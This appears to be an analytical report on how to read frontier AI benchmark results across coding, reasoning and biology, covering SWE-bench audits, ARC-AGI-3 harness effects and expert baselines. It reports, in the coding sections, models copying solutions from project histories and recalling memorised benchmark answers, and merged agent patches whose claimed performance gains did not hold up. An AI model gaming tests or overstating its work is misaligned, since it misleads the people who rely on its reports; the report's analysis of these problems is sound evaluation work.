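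Some of the original SWE-bench problems were impossible to solve as written. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the benchmark's problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers checked each problem.

### Flawed problems and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

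In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct patch did not need. One issue is a request for a program that draws diagrams of Python code to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer happened to choose and that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not described in the issue. One pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, although the benchmark's description covers only one.

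The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The tests for the 362 unaudited problems cannot reject every correct patch, since o3 solved those problems consistently. Some of them may accept bad patches, but the audit did not look for such tests.

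OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set, over up to 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's identifier. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorized, so these results show that the models had seen some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores.

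Exposure during training matters most where the tests are unfair. One problem, from the web framework Django, can be solved only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a parameter of that name had appeared around Django 4.1. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

### Why PortBench shows wider gaps

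CAISI ran all four models in the same harness on both tests, so harness differences cannot explain the contrast. The remaining possible explanations are saturation, contamination, the type of task and the token budget.

Saturation could explain much of the difference between the two tests. Suppose that no model can pass the 82 flawed problems, so that the highest possible score is about 84%. GPT-5.5's 81% then means that it solved about 405 of the 418 sound problems, or 97%, while GPT-5.4 mini solved about 365, or 87%. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a sound problem are therefore about 4.5 times GPT-5.4 mini's, compared with 1.6 times on the raw scores and about 5 times on PortBench. On this assumption the two tests nearly agree, and SWE-bench Verified shows a smaller gap only because the scores are close to its ceiling.

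The calculation is fragile, however. One more point for GPT-5.5 would raise the factor from 4.5 to about 7, and one fewer would lower it to about 3. PortBench also gives partial credit, so its scores convert only roughly into odds. GPT-5.2's 31 successes show that models can pass some of the problems that look impossible. If GPT-5.5 also passed 31 flawed problems and GPT-5.4 mini passed none, the two models would perform almost equally on the sound ones.

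Contamination could have narrowed the gaps on SWE-bench Verified if the weaker models gained more from it, but it could not have narrowed the gaps on PortBench, which is private. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower. V4 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on both. These results are evidence that DeepSeek did not train on the public problems more than OpenAI did. They do not rule out that all four models were exposed to those problems, and OpenAI's questioning did not include any of the four.

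The tasks also differ greatly in size. In the sample of SWE-bench Verified problems used in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program, which gives it many more chances to make mistakes and takes skill in languages other than Python. A model could be good at small repairs but poor at rewriting whole programs.

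Finally, CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens per attempt on PortBench and half that on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller budget may have held back the stronger models on SWE-bench Verified, or the larger one may have helped them more on PortBench. CAISI did not publish results for either test at the other's budget.

PortBench differs from SWE-bench Verified in secrecy, task, scoring and budget, so the published scores can't separate the effects of these differences. Giving the same models a private set of new issues in the SWE-bench format would help test for contamination. If their scores were still as close as on SWE-bench Verified, contamination would not be the explanation. Repeating PortBench with half the budget would help measure the effect of budget. Until someone runs these experiments, the estimate of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 in software engineering ranges from two points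 on SWE-bench Verified to 18 on PortBench. The two-point lead is small enough to be chance, since its standard error is about 2.5 points with 500 problems and independent failures.

### The replacement had the same faults

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to be harder. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The pass rate of leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

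In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

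The best model's score of 80.3% is odd for a test with so many broken tasks. The model passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 are sound by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. A model could pass others by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement.

The rise in scores was still mostly real progress on the test. Even if the best model had passed all 249 broken tasks, it would have passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. The earlier score of 23.3% represents about 170 tasks, so that model passed at most 35% of the sound ones. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled, though copied solutions may have contributed to the increase.

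The effect of faulty tests on a comparison between two models depends on whether the faults affect both models equally. If a fraction w of the tasks have tests that no patch can pass, or that every patch passes, the difference between the models' scores is (1 − w) times their difference on the sound tasks. When w is 0.3, a ten-point lead on the sound tasks appears as a seven-point lead overall.

A benchmark flaw that favours one model can put it ahead of an equally capable one. If models A and B solve the same number of sound SWE-bench Verified problems, but A also passes 31 flawed ones because it has memorised their hidden requirements, A finishes 6.2 points ahead. That is more than the five points separating Opus 4.6 from V4 Pro in CAISI's results. Weak tests can also hide a real difference. If A fixes a bug everywhere it occurs and B fixes only the example in the issue, both may pass.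 OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the most common flaw for 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro problems, while its agents did so for only 4.1%, so automated checking may miss weak tests more often than other flaws.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even perfect tests would check only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with its own documentation and tests.

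METR's *Research Update* (2025) was a small first attempt to measure the difference between passing tests and doing the work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human developers had written. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none fit to merge. They estimated that the four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation.

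In the larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

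The drop varied between models. METR converted both sets of results into the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

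GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is tied for last in the maintainers' judgment. METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, a difference the tests could not measure.

This rank reversal is only suggestive. SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to get these figures, and it regards only the overall drop as robust. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each had just over 60 passing patches, so each model's acceptance rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. All the patches came from one harness, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. GPT-5, for example, might do much better with a sentence or two about the project's style. The models also had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human developers normally do.

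*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub and found that projects merged 71% of them, but only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. For changes to tests, the merge rate was 84% for OpenAI's Codex and 50% for Claude Code, but for changes to the build process, their rates were nearly equal at 87% and 88%. Developers decide which agent gets which job, so these rates don't compare the agents on the same work. Across all agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of performance improvements, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than one that mostly tries to make programs faster.

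A merged patch may also fail to do what the agent claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to have improved performance. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch helped.

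Somebody has to maintain code after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared the work of five coding agents in real projects and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than agents in general differed from people. These differences could matter a great deal to a software company, but a pass rate does not measure them.

### From code to finished software

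Good code is only one part of producing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) by 180%. It raised the number of projects that developers worked on by 50% and the number of releases (packaged versions that users install) by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the supply of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

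These figures measure the effect of using AI, so they are not evidence that one model is better than another. But Demirer and colleagues' proposed explanation is relevant to such comparisons. They argue that human work such as reviewing limits how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other.

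A simplified version with a single stage shows the consequence. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into software, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output. With H unchanged, a tool that raises X to 2.8 raises output by 24%. A tool that produces twice as much code as that raises output by 26%, which is also the most that any amount of code could achieve. A large gap between two tools in writing code would almost disappear in the finished product. The result depends on the assumption that neither tool reduces the human work. A tool whose code is easier to review would have a further advantage, which this calculation leaves out.

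*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the paper attributes an increase of 1.46 times to the tools. The company had set no limit on spending for AI tools, and the paper treats its estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

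Three new Anthropic models came out during the study, but it could not separate their effects, so it does not show whether better benchmark scores lead to more work done. The company's records did not show which model a developer was using, and each release coincided with a steep rise in how much everybody used AI. An imaginary release in August 2025, when added to the analysis, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

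The codebase made a clearer difference. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The same tools can therefore help one team much more than another.

The merge rate for pull requests, which METR's work might suggest as a better measure than tests, became less informative at this company because people checked less of the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the merge rate and the share of changes that developers later reversed both stayed fairly stable.

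### Choosing a coding tool

Coding benchmarks are still useful for choosing a programming tool. METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. CAISI's two tests differ, but all four models placed in the same order on both. A model that cannot produce a working patch is also of little use, even if its code is tidy. If one model scores 20 points higher than another on a coding test with sound tasks and no leaked answers, it is very probably the better choice for similar work in a similar harness.

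Neither a lead of two or three points near the top of SWE-bench Verified nor a tie is enough for a company to choose between two models. It would learn more by giving both models the same issues from its own repositories and having its engineers review the patches without knowing which model wrote them. To reliably detect a ten-point difference in acceptance rates, it would need about 390 patches from each model if the results were independent, and fewer if the models tend to fail on the same issues.

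Even a large lead on a coding benchmark is evidence only of a lead in programming. Claude models have tended to do better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their overall level would predict, so a buyer who needs a model for mathematics could easily choose the wrong one by relying on coding scores.

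## Reasoning: GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models

Developers use the word "reasoning" for many different tasks, from visual games to research mathematics, and a model that leads on one can trail on another. Reasoning still seems a better basis for a general claim than programming, since people need it in almost every kind of work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are a good pair to compare because the companies released them within days of each other, in early September 2026.

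Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores on the three ARC-AGI tests come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, both published by the tests' maker, the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.1, so the table uses the score of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 24 July. That score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

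| Test | Astra | Claude model | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 62.7% | Opus 5: 30.16% | ARC Prize; Astra in the Standard harness at max effort, Opus 5 at high effort |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 95.0% | Fable 5.1: 90.0% | ARC Prize; harness not stated |
| ARC-AGI-1 (easier visual puzzles) | 98.5% | Fable 5.1: 97.5% | ARC Prize; harness not stated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | Fable 5.1: 87.8% | Developer-reported by OpenAI; harness not stated |
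| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96.0% | Fable 5.1: 93.7% | Developer-reported by OpenAI; harness not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Developer-reported by OpenAI; harness not stated |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2% | Fable 5.1: 65.0% | Developer-reported by OpenAI; tools not described |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | Fable 5.1: 65.7 | Composite index, as OpenAI gives it |

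Astra leads on six of the seven tests, by margins ranging from one point to more than thirty. It trails on Humanity's Last Exam and on the composite index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Opus 5, at 63.1, is also ahead of Astra on that index, although it scored less than half of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, also looks very different on the index than on ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored 60.9 on the index, only 0.3 points less than Astra, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

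### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a two-dimensional, turn-based game that comes without instructions. The model receives the screen as text, along with the current level number, and chooses an action. It has to work out from the resulting changes what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a route to the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms.

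The score depends on both what a model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games finished. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that finishes a level after a lot of trial and error therefore scores lower than one that works it out quickly.

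The average person does not get full marks on this scale, even though people can solve all the environments, so Astra's 62.7% does not by itself show that it performs well below humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's score comes from a different, semi-private set, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

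Leading models have only recently scored high enough on ARC-AGI-3 to be compared. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Neither could really play, so the scores were almost no evidence of which was better. By July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%. But on ARC-AGI-2, a test from the same maker, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with 92.5% to Opus 5's 90.4%.

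### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

ARC Prize published results for Astra under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
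|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort settings. At max effort the Provider Adapter added 36 points, and at high effort it added 45. It was also cheaper at every setting. For example, the max-effort run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it.

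OpenAI had explained in July why the harness mattered so much. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

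Retained reasoning may not be the main cause of Astra's gain. With effort set to "none", the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping a usable record of the game presumably accounts for much of that increase. ARC Prize's results do not separate the effects of the two features.

Astra's Standard scores are also odd because it did worse at low reasoning effort than with none. If the scores measured reasoning alone, we would expect the opposite. The model may have written less useful notes at the low setting, or its results may vary a good deal between runs.

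### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores support

OpenAI reports only the 99.9% score in its announcement and concludes that Astra saturates the benchmark. It argues that the richer harness gives a result closer to what customers get, because ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, use the same two settings. That is a good reason to use the figure when assessing how well Astra can play these games.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

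François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has accepted general-purpose settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, he conceded that letting each company choose its settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from the Standard harness. The Opus 5 figure almost certainly does too, since ARC Prize published it before it began reporting results from the adapter. OpenAI already knew that the two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.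 News outlets repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did too.

Opus 5 can also score much higher than 30% with more tools. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report that it scored 99.95% in their own test, which used a harness that let it save and search files and run its own programs. These tools go well beyond the memory features in ARC Prize's adapter, but the result makes it doubtful that Astra would keep a 70-point lead if both models had similar support.

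The best comparison is therefore Astra's 62.7% with Opus 5's 30.16%, though it is not quite even because ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, which reduces its lead from 33 points to 25, although the two companies' "high" settings may not use the same amount of computation. At low effort, Astra would have ranked below Opus 5.

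These results are good evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5 at learning unfamiliar games when it must rely on its own notes. They do not show that Astra is better than Fable 5.1, which has no score, or how far apart Astra and Opus 5 would be in their developers' products. ARC Prize calls Astra a clear step forward but does not claim it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much real work lacks.

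### Mathematics, expert questions and command-line work

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4, but that lead comes from very few problems. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40, Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Opus 5 solved 30. A difference of four problems could be due to chance (p is about 0.2 by Fisher's exact test). Astra's ten-problem lead over Opus 5 is much harder to explain by chance (p is about 0.003).

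OpenAI had been behind on this test a few months earlier. When Epoch AI tested Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it scored 88% on Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch used the same harness and maximum reasoning effort for all the models. OpenAI went from that deficit to a small lead in one or two releases.

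FrontierMath also has a possible source of bias. The software company Vellum notes that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders cannot rule out that access to similar problems helped Astra, although this does not mean that OpenAI trained Astra on the benchmark's problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic subjects, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 7.8 points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Favouritism towards Fable in the reporting is also unlikely, because OpenAI published the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, gives almost the same scores, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for Astra.

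It is unclear why Astra does worse on this exam. Both models could use tools, but the gap does not seem to come from weaker search skills, since Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, compared with 87.4% for Fable 5 and 90.8% for Opus 5. Astra is also slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Astra may know less about the exam's more obscure subjects, or Anthropic may have given its model better tools for this test, in which case the gap would not reflect a difference between the models themselves.

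Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A gap that small can depend on how the tester counts refusals. Fable 5.1 has safety filters that block many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and testers can have another Claude model answer instead. Vals AI did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the test (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with the other models' help and 79.03% when Vals counted every task they helped with as a failure. This six-point difference is almost three times Astra's lead on the newer version.

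The lower score better describes Fable 5.1 alone, as customers receive it. But a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so the lower score may understate its ability. Comparing scores can therefore confuse a model's ability with its developer's restrictions.

### New models in November

ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% eight days later. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for the original Astra, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter run and not the Standard one, so the newer scores may also come from the adapter. They therefore cannot establish that Anthropic closed a 33-point gap in two months. The test does, however, no longer separate the companies' best models, at least under the conditions used for these scores.

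The gap on Humanity's Last Exam widened instead. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 17 points more than the original Astra, though Fable 5.2 is about two months newer. In the same table, Fable 5.1 is also well ahead of the original Astra on this test but behind it on others. On Chartography, which asks models to read charts without tools, the original Astra scored 71.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 44.8%.

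The leading model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a command line, changed within days. Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 68.1% for the original Astra, which OpenAI had scored at 64.6% in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then claimed a new record, nine percentage points above the original Astra. A claim about which company's models reason better can go out of date before anyone has independently tested both models.

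### How training can leave a gap in one domain

Suppose two models are equal, and the developer of one then trains it on many more mathematics problems. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Some of what the model learns, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad plan, could also help it in law or medicine. Other lessons, such as recognising a familiar type of equation, are useful only in mathematics. If most of the improvement comes from these narrower lessons, the trained model will lead only in mathematics.

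Something similar may have happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's published figures, the Terminal-Bench-Science score rose from 21.4% to 52.6%, the FrontierMath Tier 4 score stayed at 87.8%, and the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, fell from 69.9% to 67.4%. OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the Terminal-Bench-Science score rose by 42 points and the DeepSWE score by 1.4.

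Neither company has disclosed enough about its training to confirm the cause. A small improvement in a model can also produce a large gain on a test with many tasks that were slightly too hard for it, but almost no gain on a test whose remaining tasks are extremely hard.

Researchers can examine transfer more directly in open-weight models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 such models that developers had trained to reason. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, coding, planning by agents, and ordinary tasks such as following instructions. To measure transfer, the study divided a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics:

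T = 100 × (relative gain on other tasks) / (relative gain in mathematics).

If training raises a model's mathematics scores by 40% and its other scores by 10%, T is 25. If the other scores instead fall by 4%, T is −10. The ratio is unstable when the gain in mathematics is small, and a model that starts with very low scores can easily show a large relative gain.

Most models that had become good at mathematics did not improve comparably in other areas. But they had different starting points and training data, so comparing them could not isolate the cause. Huan and colleagues therefore trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers.

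The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while fine-tuning often made the model worse at general tasks. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. The researchers think this is because imitation pulls a model away from what it already does well, whereas reinforcement learning mostly adjusts its existing behaviour.

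So mathematical training can transfer well, but a high mathematics score does not show whether it has. The experiment used a single fairly small model and only mathematics problems, while leading developers train much larger models on many domains and combine several methods. We can't infer from the results how much of Astra's mathematical ability carries over to other work.

Some of the best evidence of transfer in the leading models comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact algebraic notation to record the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and formulated equations for reflections. Both models seem to have applied skills from mathematics or programming to games that came without instructions. The developers may have trained them on similar games, in which case less transfer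 was involved.

### Whether "reasoning" names one ability

Opus 5 leads Astra by 6.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but Astra leads by 24.4 points on FrontierMath Tier 4. If a single ability determined all these scores, the same model should lead on both tests, apart from the effects of chance and differences in test conditions. Both leads are too large to be due to chance. Different tools might explain Opus 5's lead, but unless they do, the two models have different strengths.

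ARC Prize's results show the same problem within one family of tests. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. A different harness could account for part of that gap, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory over many turns, while ARC-AGI-2 puzzles present all their information at once.

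None of this rules out a general component. Scores on the ARC tests have mostly risen together as developers released better models, much as scores in different domains do, and a model that fails almost everything on ARC-AGI-2 is very unlikely to do well on ARC-AGI-3. But the leading models differ in what people call reasoning, which includes at least three abilities that these tests weight differently: learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment, solving hard mathematical problems, and using specialist knowledge. Astra has better results on the first two, while the Claude models have better results on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on specialist knowledge.

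## Biology: answering expert questions and helping in a laboratory

People mean more than specialist knowledge when they call a model good at biology. They may mean that it answers hard written questions by recalling facts and reasoning from them, that it can work out why an experiment failed (troubleshooting), or that its help improves what people achieve at the laboratory bench (uplift).

A developer can test a model on written questions, including troubleshooting questions, in a few hours. Measuring uplift takes volunteers, a laboratory and weeks of work, so there are far fewer results. People may therefore rely on written scores to judge how much a model would help someone, including someone who wants to do harm.

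### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods in virology and failed experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Leading models outperform experts on tests of this kind, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

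The experts scored low on VCT. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert average of 22%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, reports an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that need no image, and places Beam among the highest-scoring models on those questions.

A VCT question can have several right answers, so virologists who average 22% may still judge most individual statements correctly. Suppose a question lists five statements and earns a mark only if all five judgments are correct. An expert who is right about each statement 74% of the time, independently, would earn the mark on 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions. A model that is right about each statement 85% of the time would earn it on 44%, doubling the expert's score with an advantage of 11 percentage points on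 single statements.

Both reports left out the questions with images, which make up 172 of the 279. The remaining questions describe a problem in words, while a person working in a laboratory would first have to notice it. One text-only set has 101 questions and the other has 107. With about a hundred questions, the difference between two models that each score around 40% has a standard error of about seven points, so small leads on the text-only test are weak evidence that one model is better.

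The *Beam Model Technical Report* sensibly treats VCT as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Even for knowledge alone, though, "better than experts" on VCT means better than the average expert, and other tests use different thresholds.

### Finding faults in protocols

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models, against several kinds of expert baseline. They tested the ordinary model and a version they had adapted to be as capable as possible in biology and not to refuse questions. The table compares the adapted version with other companies' open-weight models on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

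| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Adapted gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about biological threats | about 20% (approximate) | no clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | short answers about errors in laboratory protocols | 54% (80th percentile of experts) | slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
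| TroubleshootingBench | short answers about errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | clearly ahead |

The adapted model scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response but below the experts at debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had given it extra training for that skill. The long written answers alone would suggest that gpt-oss has overtaken experts but has no lead over other open-weight models. On the debugging tests, it seems to lead those models, slightly on one test and clearly on the other, but not to have caught up with the experts.

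Some of this contrast may come from how OpenAI set the baselines. A baseline of about 20% is easier to beat than the score of an expert near the top of a group. The experts' most common answer is also a demanding standard, because a group tends to do better than its average member. If nine people each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority will be right 73% of the time.

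The human baseline on ProtocolQA depends on the version of the test. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reports that Anthropic's product scored 83%, compared with 79% for humans. OpenAI's figure for a strong expert was 54%, but OpenAI had rewritten the test to require short written answers. If Anthropic used an easier version, the two baselines measure human performance on different tasks. The published figures therefore don't establish that Claude had overtaken experts at debugging protocols while gpt-oss had not.

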